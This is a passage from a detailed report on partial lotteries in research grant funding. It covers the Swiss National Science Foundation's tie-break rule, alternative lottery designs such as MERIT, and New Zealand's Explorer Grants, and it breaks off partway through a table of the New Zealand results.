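To hold a tie-break lottery, a funder has to decide what counts as a tie. The difference between average scores of 5.0 and 5.1 is weak evidence that one proposal is better than the other. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) presents a rule for deciding which differences are too uncertain to act on.

Members of SNSF panels score proposals from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding). The rule starts from a statistical model of these scores:

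yᵢⱼ = m + θᵢ + λᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is reviewer j's score for proposal i, m is the average of all scores, θᵢ is the proposal's quality relative to that average, λᵢⱼ is how strict or generous the reviewer is, and εᵢⱼ is random error. If one reviewer usually scores half a point below the others, the model adds roughly half a point to that reviewer's scores. This correction matters mainly when reviewers don't score some proposals, for example because of a conflict of interest. A strict reviewer who scores every proposal lowers all the averages equally, so the ranking doesn't change.

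The model is Bayesian: it starts with rough assumptions about each unknown quantity and uses the scores to narrow them down. It produces a range of plausible qualities for each proposal instead of a single number. A computer draws thousands of plausible sets of qualities and ranks the proposals in each set. A proposal's average rank across these draws is its expected rank:

ERᵢ = 1 + the sum, over every other proposal k, of P(θₖ ≥ θᵢ)

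For example, if a proposal has two rivals, and they have a 20% and a 40% chance of being at least as good, its expected rank is 1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.6.

The funder orders the proposals by expected rank and places a provisional funding line at the last one it can afford. It also calculates a 50% credible interval for each proposal's rank, a range with a 50% chance of containing the true rank if the model is right. The funder then funds proposals whose whole interval is better than the line, rejects those whose whole interval is worse, and draws lots among those whose interval contains the line.

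Heyard and colleagues call the 50% figure "a political choice". A 95% interval would be wider and put more proposals into the draw, but lotteries are controversial and the SNSF wanted to keep them small. The number of proposals in a Swiss draw therefore depends on how uncertain the panel's scores are and how much randomness the SNSF thinks people will accept. When Heyard and colleagues applied the rule to fellowship applications from February 2020, three of the five panels needed no draw. In each of the other two, four applicants would have drawn lots for two fellowships.

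They also tested the model on simulated panels, where they knew the true ranking. Ten reviewers, one of them much more erratic than the rest, scored 50 proposals. The typical error in a proposal's rank fell from about 2.1 places with plain averages to 1.9 with the simplest version of the model. This modest gain came from how the model ranked proposals, not from drawing lots.

Like a plain average, the model can't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares. Agreement among members also narrows the intervals, so a proposal that every member scores too low may not enter the draw.

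### A worked example

The following example has six proposals and three awards. It uses quality scores, where 10 is best, whereas the Swiss rule uses ranks, where 1 is best. The funding line is 7, the estimated score of the third-best proposal.

| Proposal | Estimated quality | Interval | Chance in a fundable pool | Chance under the Swiss rule | Swiss rule if E's interval reaches 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
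| A | 9 | 8 to 10 | 3/5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 7.5 | 6.5 to 8.5 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| C | 7 | 5.5 to 8 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| D | 6.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| E | 6 | 5 to 6.9 | 3/5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| F | 4 | 3 to 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Swiss rule, A wins an award because its whole interval is above 7, while E and F lose because theirs are below it. A lottery among B, C and D decides the two remaining awards.

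A fundable-pool lottery that admits every proposal with an estimate above 5 gives A to E the same chance. The panel is sure that A is better than E, because the lowest plausible value for A is higher than the highest for E. Yet there is a 30% chance that E wins an award and A doesn't. A funder would struggle to justify that result to A's applicants.

The Swiss rule avoids this problem, but it lets a tiny difference in score decide who enters the lottery, even though lotteries are supposed to stop such differences from deciding who gets money. If the top of E's interval rises from 6.9 to 7.1, the interval contains the funding line, and E's chance of a grant jumps from 0 to 1/2. The chances of B, C and D each fall from 2/3 to 1/2, although nobody has changed their mind about them.

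### MERIT and the worst case

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, designed a lottery called MERIT to deal with both problems. It never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose interval is entirely higher. Within that limit, it chooses each proposal's chance of an award, pᵢ, to solve

max over p of [ min over σ of (the sum of pᵢ for the proposals in the top k of σ) ]

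where k is the number of awards and σ is any ranking that the intervals allow. In other words, MERIT looks for the chances that would fund as many of the true top k as possible, on average, if the true ranking turned out to be the least favourable one.

In the example, A must be in the true top three because only B and C could be better. F can't be in the top three. Any two of B, C, D and E could take the other two places, so MERIT funds A and gives each of those four a 1/2 chance. Whatever the true ranking is, this funds two of the best three proposals on average. The Swiss rule guarantees an average of only 1.67, because the true top three might be A, E and one of B, C or D, and E has no chance. The fundable-pool lottery guarantees 1.8, and funding A, B and C guarantees 1. Raising the top of E's interval to 7.1 changes nothing under MERIT, since E already overlapped with B, C and D and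 is still clearly worse than A.

The drawback of this stability is that B and E get the same chance even though B's estimate is 1.5 points higher, because MERIT's result depends only on whether intervals overlap, not on how much. In simulations based on the kind of model the SNSF uses, MERIT still selected about as many of the best proposals as the Swiss rule did.

A funder's choice of intervals can matter more than its choice of lottery. Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss rule and MERIT to 353 proposals from a 2020 SNSF round. With the SNSF's own intervals, the Swiss rule put 3.7% of the proposals (about 13) into the draw, and MERIT put in 3.4%. The researchers then built more cautious intervals by replacing each missing score with the lowest and highest scores it could have been. With those intervals, both rules put 26.9% of the proposals (about 95) into the draw.

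In the same data, raising the number of awards from 89 to 90 under the Swiss rule cut some proposals' chances of funding from 75% to 52%. An extra award moves the funding line, which can bring new competitors into the draw. MERIT can also lower a proposal's chances when an award is added, and Goldberg and colleagues proved that no rule can always avoid this while also giving the best worst-case guarantee.

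### Smooth lotteries

In the example, MERIT is less abrupt than the Swiss rule, but that isn't always true. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, May 2026), by the same researchers, tested both rules on review scores from two machine-learning conferences. Under either rule, changing one review by one point could change a paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3.

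Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes a proposal's chance rise in a straight line with its score uᵢ:

pᵢ = w·uᵢ + b, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1

The funder chooses the slope w, and b is whatever number makes the chances add up to the number of awards. A steep slope works almost like ordinary ranking, and a flat one almost like a lottery among everyone. With a slope of 0.5, the six proposals in the example have chances of 1, 0.84, 0.59, 0.49, 0.09 and 0. If E's estimate rises from 6 to 6.2, its chance rises from 0.09 to 0.16, and B, C and D each lose 0.025.

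This makes it possible to limit any one reviewer's influence. If five reviewers score a proposal and one of them changes a score by a point, the average moves by 0.2 and the proposal's chance by at most 0.1. A bigger budget also never reduces anyone's chance. The cost is that the funder sometimes passes over a better-scoring proposal. For k awards among n proposals, the expected loss in total score compared with funding the top k is at most

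k(1 − k/n) / 4w

With three awards, six proposals and a slope of 0.5, the loss can be at most 0.75 points. In the example, it is about 0.27 points out of 23.5.

Smoothness can conflict with MERIT's ban on funding a clearly worse proposal ahead of a better one. If the intervals are very narrow and don't overlap, the ban forces the funder to take the top k proposals. A tiny change in score could then swap the two proposals on either side of the cutoff, and one applicant's chance of funding would fall from 1 to 0. Goldberg and colleagues recommend MERIT to funders that don't trust the numbers on their scoring scale, and the Clipped Linear Lottery to those mainly worried about the influence of single reviews. They have tested the Clipped Linear Lottery on past and simulated scores but not yet in a live competition.

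### Honesty about noise

Fang and Casadevall, who proposed a fundable-pool lottery in 2016, described the existing system as "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". Evidence from Australia gives their complaint some support, since more than half of the funded proposals there would have been rejected by at least some simulated panels. A funder that draws lots admits that its panel can't tell which of these proposals are better.

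A funder could admit that its rankings are uncertain without a lottery, by publishing its intervals and then funding the top of the list. The better argument for a lottery is that it changes what people do. A UK government report quoted in the 2026 paper says that panellists who disagree about similar proposals can "agree to disagree" and leave the choice to chance, which saves discussion time. Cutting discussion may do little harm, since it doesn't seem to make separate panels agree more.

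A draw might also change what a rejection means. Valdivia wants funders to publish the names of all finalists and treat them as equals, so that universities can give credit to those who lost the draw. This might encourage some unsuccessful finalists to apply again, but hiring committees may not value being a finalist as highly as winning a grant.

Some people dislike lotteries because using one means admitting that reviewers can't identify the best proposals. CoARA warns that reviewers can find this hard to accept because it feels like failing. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* raises the concern that reducing the role of peer review could damage public trust in research funding.

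### Bias

A draw can't favour men, famous universities or the largest school of research. But in most partial lotteries a panel decides who enters, and the panel can be biased. In the worked example, suppose the panel underrated E by a point because it was prejudiced against E's approach. E deserved the same estimate as C, but it has no chance under the Swiss rule, while the fundable pool would give it a 3/5 chance. If the panel had underrated F by two points, F would have deserved a 6 and still been left out of both draws.

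Feliciani and colleagues simulated this problem. In their model, a panel's mark for a proposal is the mark it would have given under ideal conditions, plus random error, plus a bias linked to something irrelevant such as the applicant's gender. Tie-break lotteries were barely fairer than ordinary peer review, as expected if only a few proposals enter the draw. Results for lotteries with a bypass varied widely depending on how the bypass worked. A biased panel can reintroduce its bias if it chooses which proposals skip the draw.

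Shaw, writing for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, concludes that funders could make lotteries fairer by skipping the sorting stage or giving applications different chances of winning, but does not guarantee that either would work. Skipping the sorting stage would remove the panel's bias, but it would also stop the panel from rejecting hopeless proposals, which is what it does best.

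Even an unbiased draw can have a lopsided result. CoARA points out that all the money could go to one discipline by chance, and that no lottery can help people who never apply. If an alignment program funds five of 20 proposals by lottery, and four of the 20 are theoretical, there is a 28% chance that no theoretical proposal wins. Valdivia suggests separate draws for different themes, each with its own budget, which would prevent this.

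### Effort spent on applications

*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) makes an economic argument for lotteries. Funders value proposals only as a way to find good projects, and writing them takes time that researchers could have spent on research.

In their model, a researcher has a project of value v and decides how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal has a better chance but takes more time, though less for a researcher with a better idea. The researcher chooses the strength x that maximises

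(v₀ + v)·η(x) − (1 − r)·c(v, x)

where v₀ is the private value of a grant, such as prestige or promotion, and η(x) is the chance of winning. The cost c(v, x) is the value of the research given up while writing, and r is the share of that cost that the researcher recovers because writing sharpens the idea.

Competition makes researchers spend more time on proposals. If a panel judged proposals perfectly, each winner would have to write a proposal strong enough that researchers with slightly worse projects would not find it worth competing. For the winner with the least valuable project, the time spent on the proposal would then be worth as much as the grant. If many applicants competed for a single award, science would gain nothing from it.

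Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the model with project values from 0.25 to 1, where good ideas are rarer than poor ones. They assume a perfect panel and no private rewards. Funding the best 15% of projects then gives an average value of 0.81 per award, but the effort of applying uses up 0.63, so science gains 0.18. If the funder instead makes the same number of awards by lot among the best 45%, the average value falls to 0.66. The effort of applying falls further, to 0.38, because qualifying is easier and a place in the draw is worth less than a grant, so the gain rises to 0.28 per award.

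Gross and Bergstrom proved that the efficiency gained from a partial lottery depends on the share of proposals that qualify for the draw, not the share that win. A funder whose budget shrinks can therefore keep its competition equally efficient, per award, by keeping the pool the same size. Private rewards make applicants work harder without improving the choice of projects, and when few proposals win, a funding program could do science more harm than good.

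These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data. Real panels are also much noisier than the perfect one in the calculation, so the advantage of a lottery would probably be smaller in practice. Noise reduces the waste because applicants gain less from polishing a proposal if reviewers can't tell good from great. A lottery might also attract more applicants, and the model leaves out both this effect and the resources spent on reviewing.

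Two reforms suggest that researchers work as hard on applications as the prize and the competition require, whatever the application format. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications, and researchers spent more time on them. Two NSF divisions introduced a two-stage competition in 2012, partly to reduce applicants' workload, but it made little difference.

A tie-break lottery would save applicants very little effort. If 13 of 353 proposals enter the draw, almost everyone is still competing for a place above the funding line. Saving more effort depends on drawing from a large pool of fundable proposals, but that design is also the most likely to pass over an outstanding proposal unless the best ones can bypass the draw.

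### Unorthodox work

The earliest funders to draw lots mostly hoped to support unusual ideas. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) lists two New Zealand programs and one at the Volkswagen Foundation that all aimed to encourage novel research. Gillies, who warned that majority schools of thought squeeze out small ones, also favours random selection.

*Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, a separate paper by Avin, tests the idea with a computer simulation. The simulation represents a field of research as a landscape. Each point is a possible project, its height is the project's importance, and neighbouring points are similar projects. Simulated scientists work on grants of two to seven years. When a grant ends, the scientist tries to move to the highest neighbouring point, and must then compete for money with newcomers who start at random points. A finished project loses its importance,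 and a major discovery makes similar projects less important but creates a new hill elsewhere.

Avin simulated 50 years of research under several ways of choosing whom to fund. Under peer review, reviewers picked the most important projects they could see, which were those within two steps of past or present work. A lottery picked projects at random from the whole landscape of possible projects. On large landscapes, the lottery led to more important discoveries because reviewers kept funding projects close to the ones they already knew. A mixed system that Avin calls triage gave half the money to the best visible projects and drew lots for the other half among projects the reviewers could not see. Triage outperformed peer review even when reviewers could see four or five steps away. When reviewers could see every project, choosing by merit worked best.

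Much of this result depends on how short-sighted the simulated reviewers are. Avin justified the two-step limit with the novelty penalty in Boudreau's experiment, whose size is uncertain. The simulated reviewers also reject every project they can't see, whereas real reviewers sometimes take a chance on one. And every simulated project succeeds, so the lottery never wastes money on a proposal that makes no sense.

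The simulation also gives weak support to the lotteries that funders run. Its lottery reaches unexplored areas because no panel filters the candidates. In a tie-break lottery, a proposal that the panel doesn't understand will probably score too low to enter the draw. Triage is closer to a fund reserved for work outside the panel's expertise, where proposals are checked for basic competence and then enter a draw. An alignment program could use such a fund for proposals from schools of thought that have nobody on the panel.

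### Evidence about what grants achieve

A lottery can supply some of the missing evidence about rejected projects, because its winners and losers differ only by chance. If a funder follows both groups for several years, any systematic difference between them is an effect of the grant rather than of the researchers' talent or the quality of their ideas. This also works when proposals have unequal chances, as in MERIT or a smooth lottery, because the funder knows each proposal's chance and can adjust for it.

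A study of a lottery with seven winners and six losers would reliably detect only a very large effect of funding, about 1.6 standard deviations. With 50 of each, it could detect an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. A funder with small rounds would have to combine many years of results, and losers who find money elsewhere would make the effect look smaller.

The comparison can also measure only how a grant affects proposals that entered the draw, not whether the panel was right about those it excluded or allowed to bypass the draw. To test whether review scores predict success within the pool, the funder could keep the scores and check whether winners with higher scores did better. A fundable-pool lottery suits this test because it funds proposals from the bottom of the pool as well as the top.

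### Whether a funder can gain by randomising

The paper that introduced MERIT also contains a simple proof that counts against lotteries. Suppose a funder knows how likely every possible set of review scores is for proposals of any given quality. It can then work out the expected value, V(S), of funding any set of proposals S. A lottery that picks each set with probability p(S) has an expected value of

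the sum of p(S)·V(S) over all sets

A lottery's expected value is a weighted average of the values of the sets of proposals it could fund, and an average can't be higher than its largest component. The funder can therefore always do at least as well by funding the best set. The proof holds for any measure of value, including one that rewards variety, so a funder that wants several schools of research in its portfolio can choose them deliberately.

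The SNSF's rule uses a complete probability model to find uncertain proposals and then draws lots among them. But under that model, making the best choice directly would do at least as well as the lottery. The table shows how much each rule would lose in the worked example if the estimates are right, and what it would guarantee if the funder trusts only the intervals.

| Rule | Expected total quality of the three awards | Guaranteed number of the true top three, averaged over draws |
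|---|---|---|
| Fund the top three | 23.5 | 1.00 |
| Swiss rule | 23.2 | 1.67 |
| Clipped Linear Lottery, slope 0.5 | 23.2 | 1.58 |
| MERIT | 22.7 | 2.00 |
| Fundable pool | 21.8 | 1.80 |

The Swiss rule loses about 1% of the expected quality. A lottery can easily be worth that if it saves applicants' time, spares the panel a long argument or produces evidence for later rounds. The proof covers only the value of the funded proposals, so it leaves out these benefits. It therefore refutes only the claim that randomising selects better proposals when reviewers are unsure.

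Goldberg and colleagues defend even that claim for funders that can't assign probabilities at all, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. Such a funder may know that a proposal's quality lies between 5 and 8 but not which values are more likely. It can't calculate an expected value, so the proof doesn't apply, and protecting itself against the worst case becomes a reasonable aim.

A funder choosing between schools of alignment research is in a similar position. Suppose control researchers would give a proposal for a new definition of agency a score of 3, agent foundations researchers would give it a 9, and the funder doesn't know who is right. The funder could use 3 to 9 as the proposal's interval. MERIT would then probably put the proposal in the draw, whereas its average score of 6 might be too low for an award.

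There are two good reasons to be cautious about this. A weak proposal with one friendly reviewer would also get a wide interval, and Wang found no sign that choosing papers with a lone supporter yields better papers than a lottery does. The worst-case guarantee also holds only before the draw. In the example, MERIT guarantees two of the true top three on average, but once it has drawn A, B and C, the true top three could still be A, D and E. The funder would have chosen A, B and C by ranking too, with the same guarantee that at least one is in the true top three.

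Few funders are completely ignorant, either. A program officer who thinks the definition of agency has about a one-in-ten chance of mattering a great deal can roughly compare it with the backdoor proposals. If the officer is willing to act on that guess, the proof applies again, and the remaining reasons to draw lots are that it saves time, it is fair and the funder can learn from it.

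## The Swiss lottery in operation

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) supports research in all academic disciplines, mostly with government money, and awarded about 1.2 billion Swiss francs in 2025. It was the first national funder to allow lotteries in all its schemes. The SNSF uses its lottery to break ties at the funding line, so its records show how often panels fail to separate proposals there. Outside evaluators have also asked Swiss applicants and reviewers what they think of the procedure.

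### The trial of 2019

The SNSF first drew lots for Postdoc.Mobility fellowships, which pay for postdoctoral researchers to spend up to two years abroad. According to *The experimental research funder's handbook*, a guide to new funding methods, staff began planning the trial in spring 2018 and ran it in the two calls of 2019. The SNSF's announcement for applicants, *Postdoc.Mobility* (2018), confirms that the draws would start with the call of 1 February 2019. Research Professional News' *'Unbiased' approach will be used if peer review and debates cannot separate* dates the trial to 2018–2020, which seems to include the preparations.

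The SNSF was expecting many more applications for these fellowships, and its panels had trouble choosing between applications near the funding line. Marco Bieri of the SNSF said in *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* (Trentacosti, 2021) that panels forced to make such choices may show bias or apply irrelevant criteria. A lottery was legal because the Swiss Federal Supreme Court had ruled in 2012 that decisions may be made by lot if the procedure is transparent, credible and equal for all contestants.

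Two panel members scored each application. The panels then funded the best applications, rejected the weakest, and met to discuss the rest. If a panel couldn't separate the applications at the funding line, staff wrote the application numbers on slips of paper and sealed the slips in opaque capsules. A panel member drew the capsules from a transparent bowl while a camera recorded the draw. Of the 296 applications in the trial, only 12 entered a draw, four in February and eight in August.

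The SNSF also used the August call to test whether it needed panel meetings. Bieri, Roser and colleagues (2021), in *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, added a third reviewer to the two panel members and ranked the 134 applications by written scores alone. The result matched the official decision for 81% of all applications, but for only 64% of the 67 that the panels had discussed, where chance would have produced about 50%. Two separate panels would probably have agreed even less, since both methods here used the same two panel members' scores.

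Twenty-six applications had a different result under the simulated method, but only eight had entered the official draw. Some of the 26 differed because the simulated method had its own draw for applications with identical scores. Even so, panels that decide for themselves when to use a draw probably send fewer proposals to it than their uncertainty justifies.

Applicants asked a few technical questions about the lottery, and none objected to it. Panel members worried that it would harm the SNSF's reputation or make reviewing less rigorous, but became more comfortable with it over time. The number of applications did not rise. This is some evidence against the fear that lotteries attract people hoping to get lucky, although any application had only a very small chance of being entered into this one.

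### From one scheme to all of them

The handbook gives both 2020 and 2021 as the year the SNSF decided to extend the lottery. The SNSF introduced its unified evaluation procedure of April 2022 in *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*, where it states that the lottery option has existed since 2021. The unified procedure replaced the separate methods of most schemes and changed the scoring scale from six points to nine.

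The SNSF also changed who decides on a draw. In the trial, panels had looked for groups of similar scores by eye, which was hard when there was no obvious gap near the funding line. The SNSF now finds these groups with its statistical ranking. Panels judge only scientific quality, and a committee of the Research Council, the body of researchers that makes the SNSF's funding decisions, sets the funding line.

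SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* describes the rule in force in December 2026. At least two outside experts usually review a proposal, followed by at least two panel members. The panel may reject clearly weak proposals without a detailed discussion, but it should generally discuss at least half of all proposals. Any member can ask to discuss a proposal on the rejection list. After each discussion the members vote separately, and nobody sees the votes until everyone has voted.

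When a committee has money for only some of a group of equally good proposals, it may draw lots among them or reject the whole group. If five proposals are tied and there is money for two, a draw gives each a 40% chance, whereas rejecting all five means the committee makes two fewer awards than it could have afforded. The published procedure doesn't specify when a committee should prefer one option to the other, so an applicant's chance can depend on how the committee's members feel about lotteries.

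Applicants who lose a draw learn that they were rejected by lottery and that the SNSF would have funded their proposal if it had had more money. Like any rejected applicant, they can appeal to the Federal Administrative Court.

### How many proposals enter the draw

In 2024 the SNSF hired three consultancies to evaluate the unified procedure and a new CV format. They reported in December in CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024). They surveyed three groups:

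| Group | Invited | Responded | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,099 | 2,004 | 25% |
| Panel members | 757 | 175 | 23% |
| External reviewers | 5,889 | 996 | 17% |

They also interviewed 27 people, including 11 panel members, and analysed the scores of 3,137 proposals that 55 panels had discussed. The panels had set aside another 1,246 proposals without discussion.

In interviews, several panel members estimated that 25–33% of grants might depend on a draw, and thought 5–10% would be suitable. The records show much lower figures. About 257 proposals entered a draw, which is 8% of those discussed and 6% of those submitted. The table gives both shares for some of the schemes, along with the share of awards that went to winners of a draw.

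| Scheme | Share of submitted proposals in the draw | Share of discussed proposals in the draw | Share of all awards decided by the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project funding, life sciences | 8% | 11% | 14% |
| Project funding, mathematics, natural sciences and engineering | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| Project funding, social sciences and humanities | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Postdoc.Mobility, social sciences and humanities | 6% | 16% | 6% |
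| Agora (science communication) | 12% | 17% | 9% |
| SOR4D (research with partners in the Global South) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All schemes analysed | 6% | 8% | 9% |

In the social sciences and humanities, project funding and Postdoc.Mobility each sent 6% of submitted proposals to the draw. The project panels discussed nearly every proposal, so about 6% of the proposals they discussed entered the draw. The Postdoc.Mobility panels discussed only 35% of applications, and 16% of those entered the draw. Members of these panels who think only of the proposals they discussed will therefore overestimate how much the SNSF leaves to chance.

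The evaluators called the members' worries largely unfounded because 6% is within the 5–10% range that members thought suitable. But that range referred to funded grants, for which the correct figure is 9%. This is only just within the range, and the 14% for life sciences projects is above it.

Averages also hide large differences between panels, so an accurate account of one panel could be wrong about the SNSF as a whole. Thirteen of the 55 panels sent nothing to the draw, while three sent more than a quarter of the proposals they discussed. The highest share was 29%, in two small fellowship panels, which sent about four and about six proposals respectively. The largest draw was probably in a life sciences panel that sent 17% of its 246 proposals, or about 42.

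### What the draw changes

CultureBase and its partners also compared the official results with a simple ranking by average score. They assumed the same number of awards, with lots drawn only among proposals tied at the funding line. The percentages below are shares of all discussed proposals.

| Result under a ranking by averages | Sent to the draw by the SNSF |
|---|---|
| Funded outright | 3.3% |
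| Rejected outright | 3.7% |
| Sent to a draw anyway | 1.2% |
| Total | 8.2% |

The SNSF's method therefore held draws for about 104 proposals that a plain ranking would have funded and about 116 that it would have rejected. On average, 60% of the proposals in a draw won. If each proposal had that chance, the draws changed roughly 110 of the 3,137 decisions, or between 3% and 4%, from what a plain ranking would have given.

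Outside the draw, the two methods almost always agreed. Only about 0.2% of discussed proposals would have been funded under one method and rejected under the other, in some cases because a foreign partner agency had turned the project down. The statistical ranking matters mainly because it puts more proposals into the draw.

This is modest compared with the quarter of NSF decisions that would have changed with new reviewers. The two agencies aren't directly comparable, but it would be surprising if only 8% of the proposals Swiss panels discussed were in doubt. Most of the luck in the SNSF's decisions probably still comes from who was on the panel.

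### Why some draws are large

Panel members said the draws were large because scores were bunched together. The scale runs from 1 to 9, but 55% of nearly 40,000 votes were a 7, 8 or 9. One member felt that very low marks were offensive to people who had put so much effort into a proposal.

When scores are bunched together, the draw is larger because more proposals are close to the funding line. Suppose the line is at 7 and each proposal's average score is uncertain by 0.35 points in either direction. If the averages are half a point apart, only the proposal at 7 has a range that includes the line, and no draw is needed. If they are a tenth of a point apart, the ranges of seven proposals include it. (The Swiss rule uses ranges of rank instead of score, but close scores have the same effect.) Disagreement within the panel widens each range and brings more proposals into the draw.

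In one of the two panels with the highest share of proposals entering the draw, 57% of proposals had an average within half a point of the funding line, and the range for a typical proposal's rank covered 14% of the list. In a project panel where only 12% of proposals were that close to the line and the typical range covered 4% of the list, 1% of the discussed proposals entered the draw. However, the panel with the widest ranges sent no proposals to the draw, even though two-thirds of its 12 proposals were within half a point of the line. It is unclear whether the line happened to fall where no draw was needed or the committee avoided a draw.

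Generous marking explains only part of the bunching. The evaluators found more bunching in schemes that set aside more proposals before discussion. Removing the weak proposals, and for fellowships sometimes the outstanding ones too, leaves the panel with the middle of the field, where scores are naturally close. Asking members to use the whole scale would not help much if the remaining proposals are similar. If it led members to spread their scores just to avoid a lottery, the ranking would look more certain than the panel was.

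The evaluators treat the link between bunching, disagreement and larger draws as proof that the procedure is effective. The link proves only that the software does what its designers intended, not that the proposals in the draw are equally good. One panel member doubted that they were, describing six or seven overlapping proposals of which the top half was clearly better than the rest.

The weakness described in the complaint is real, because every proposal in a draw has the same chance even when the panel scored some of them higher. The scores show only that the panel can't confidently place these proposals above or below the line, although the SNSF describes them as having "exactly the same scientific quality".

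### Who distrusts the procedure

Most people in all three groups supported drawing lots at the funding line in principle, if the SNSF did it well. On the survey's main question about fairness, 84% of external reviewers, 70% of panel members and 52% of applicants were confident that the procedure as a whole supports a fair evaluation. Applicants' low confidence may have little to do with the lottery, since most of those interviewed didn't know the details of the procedure and judged it by the feedback they had received.

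Panel members trusted and understood the lottery and the statistical ranking less than the parts of the procedure they carried out themselves. Only 62% felt they understood the ranking at least reasonably well. A minority thought a panel avoids its responsibility when it leaves a decision to luck.

Members of the Research Council were the most sceptical. They were especially likely to think that too many proposals entered the draw, and their opinion of the unified procedure had fallen more than other panel members' had. The evaluators suggest this is because Council members have a larger role in funding decisions and are closer to the reforms. That is plausible, because a council committee has to set the line, decide whether to draw lots and answer for the result, while ordinary panel members are finished once they have voted.

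The council members were also sceptical of the new CV format, which 71% of them found of little or no use for evaluating applicants, compared with 44% of other panel members. Only 31 council members answered the survey and three gave interviews, so these figures are imprecise. They are still a warning to other funders, because an optional tie-break lottery depends on the goodwill of the people who decide whether to use it.

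### Rising demand

The SNSF's panels now have to reject more good proposals. According to SNSF's *Annual report 2025* (2026), the success rate in project funding, its largest scheme, fell from 36% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, even though the scheme had more money. Researchers submitted a record 1,451 proposals in autumn 2025, up from 944 in 2021. The government has cut the SNSF's budget by about 200 million francs for 2027 to 2029. According to SNSF's *An investment for the economy and society* (2026), it had planned a cut twice as large, but parliament rejected that in March 2026.

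A tie-break lottery does little to reduce the workload of panels and reviewers. The SNSF reports in *Project Funding* that it can't afford more panels and finds it increasingly hard to recruit outside reviewers. It could have used a larger lottery to save work, but chose to limit applications instead. Since the call of 1 April 2026, a researcher may submit only one project proposal in any 12 months, with a few exceptions.

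Applicants whose proposals lost a draw are an exception and can apply again without waiting, according to SNSF's *Greater demand, fewer financial resources*. This puts into practice the idea that losing a draw is not a judgement on the research, and it may keep some people applying who would otherwise have given up after a narrow rejection.

A lower success rate won't necessarily enlarge the draw, because its size depends on how many proposals are close to the funding line, wherever that falls. In a webinar for researchers, however, SNSF (2026) described "ever smaller differences in quality" between proposals. If that is right, panels will be unable to separate more of them. Overloaded panels may also reject more proposals without discussion, and a larger share of the proposals they do discuss would then enter the draw.

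### Fairness at the line and unusual research

The Swiss case is good evidence that a public funder can run a tie-break lottery for years, in many disciplines and within the law, without driving applicants away. It supports only a limited claim about fairness, because the draw keeps bias out of the final choice for just 8% of discussed proposals.

A draw also prevents panels from deliberately correcting an imbalance. In the August 2019 round, women had a success rate of 60% and men 50%. When Bieri and colleagues used written scores from three reviewers instead of meetings, the rates were 56% and 52%. They suggest that the panels may have considered the shortage of women in some fields, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

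The SNSF can also use its draws to measure what its grants achieve. It planned to follow the careers of fellowship applicants and compare those it funded with those who lost the draw. The 12 applications in the trial were far too few for this. The draws in the 2024 evaluation produced about 154 winners and 103 losers. If the SNSF combined all the schemes, that would be enough to detect an effect of a little over a third of a standard deviation, though adjusting for the different odds in each draw would make the comparison somewhat less precise.

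There is no comparable evidence that the lottery has led the SNSF to fund more unorthodox research. Bieri told Trentacosti that it might encourage risk-taking, but neither the report on the trial nor the 2024 evaluation measured how novel or risky the proposals were. The lottery gives a chance to some proposals that a ranking by averages would reject, and these may include ideas that divided the panel, because disagreement widens a proposal's range. But disagreement also puts into the draw some divisive proposals that a ranking by averages would have funded. The two groups were almost the same size, at 3.7% and 3.3% of discussed proposals, so the net effect on unusual work could be close to zero.

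In 2019 the SNSF created Spark, a separate scheme for unconventional ideas in which reviewers don't know who the applicants are. Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress* reports that after the first year, 80% of applicants were seeking an SNSF grant for the first time. That shows Spark reached new people, though not that their ideas were more unusual. To find out whether the tie-break lottery favours unusual work, the SNSF could ask experts who don't know the results to rate the novelty of the proposals that won a draw and of those that a ranking by average score would have funded instead.

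## Lotteries in New Zealand, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom

The Swiss lottery decides close calls in programs that otherwise rank proposals as usual. Other funders have relied more on chance, mostly in small programs for unconventional ideas. In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council became the first major government funder to choose grants by lottery, and it doesn't rank proposals for these grants. It has also let researchers compare the winners and losers of its draws.

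### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

The council's Explorer Grants pay NZ$150,000 over up to two years for early ideas in health research that might transform a field but lack the supporting data that the council's other grants require. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) report in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* that the scheme accounted for 2% of the council's annual spending. The council thought a lottery suited the scheme because comparing high-risk proposals with unpredictable results might be difficult or even inappropriate.

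Applicants submit an anonymous six-page proposal. In the original procedure, three panel members each voted yes or no on whether the idea was potentially transformative and whether it was viable. A proposal with at least two yes votes entered the lottery pool. Staff then gave every proposal in the pool a random number in Excel and funded them from the smallest number up until the money ran out. Applicants learned whether their proposal was "Declined", "Fundable but not funded" or "Funded".

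The results of the first seven rounds show how much the draw decided.

| Round | Applications | Rejected by the panel | Lost the draw | Funded | Chance of funding once in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 | 18% |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 | 85% |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
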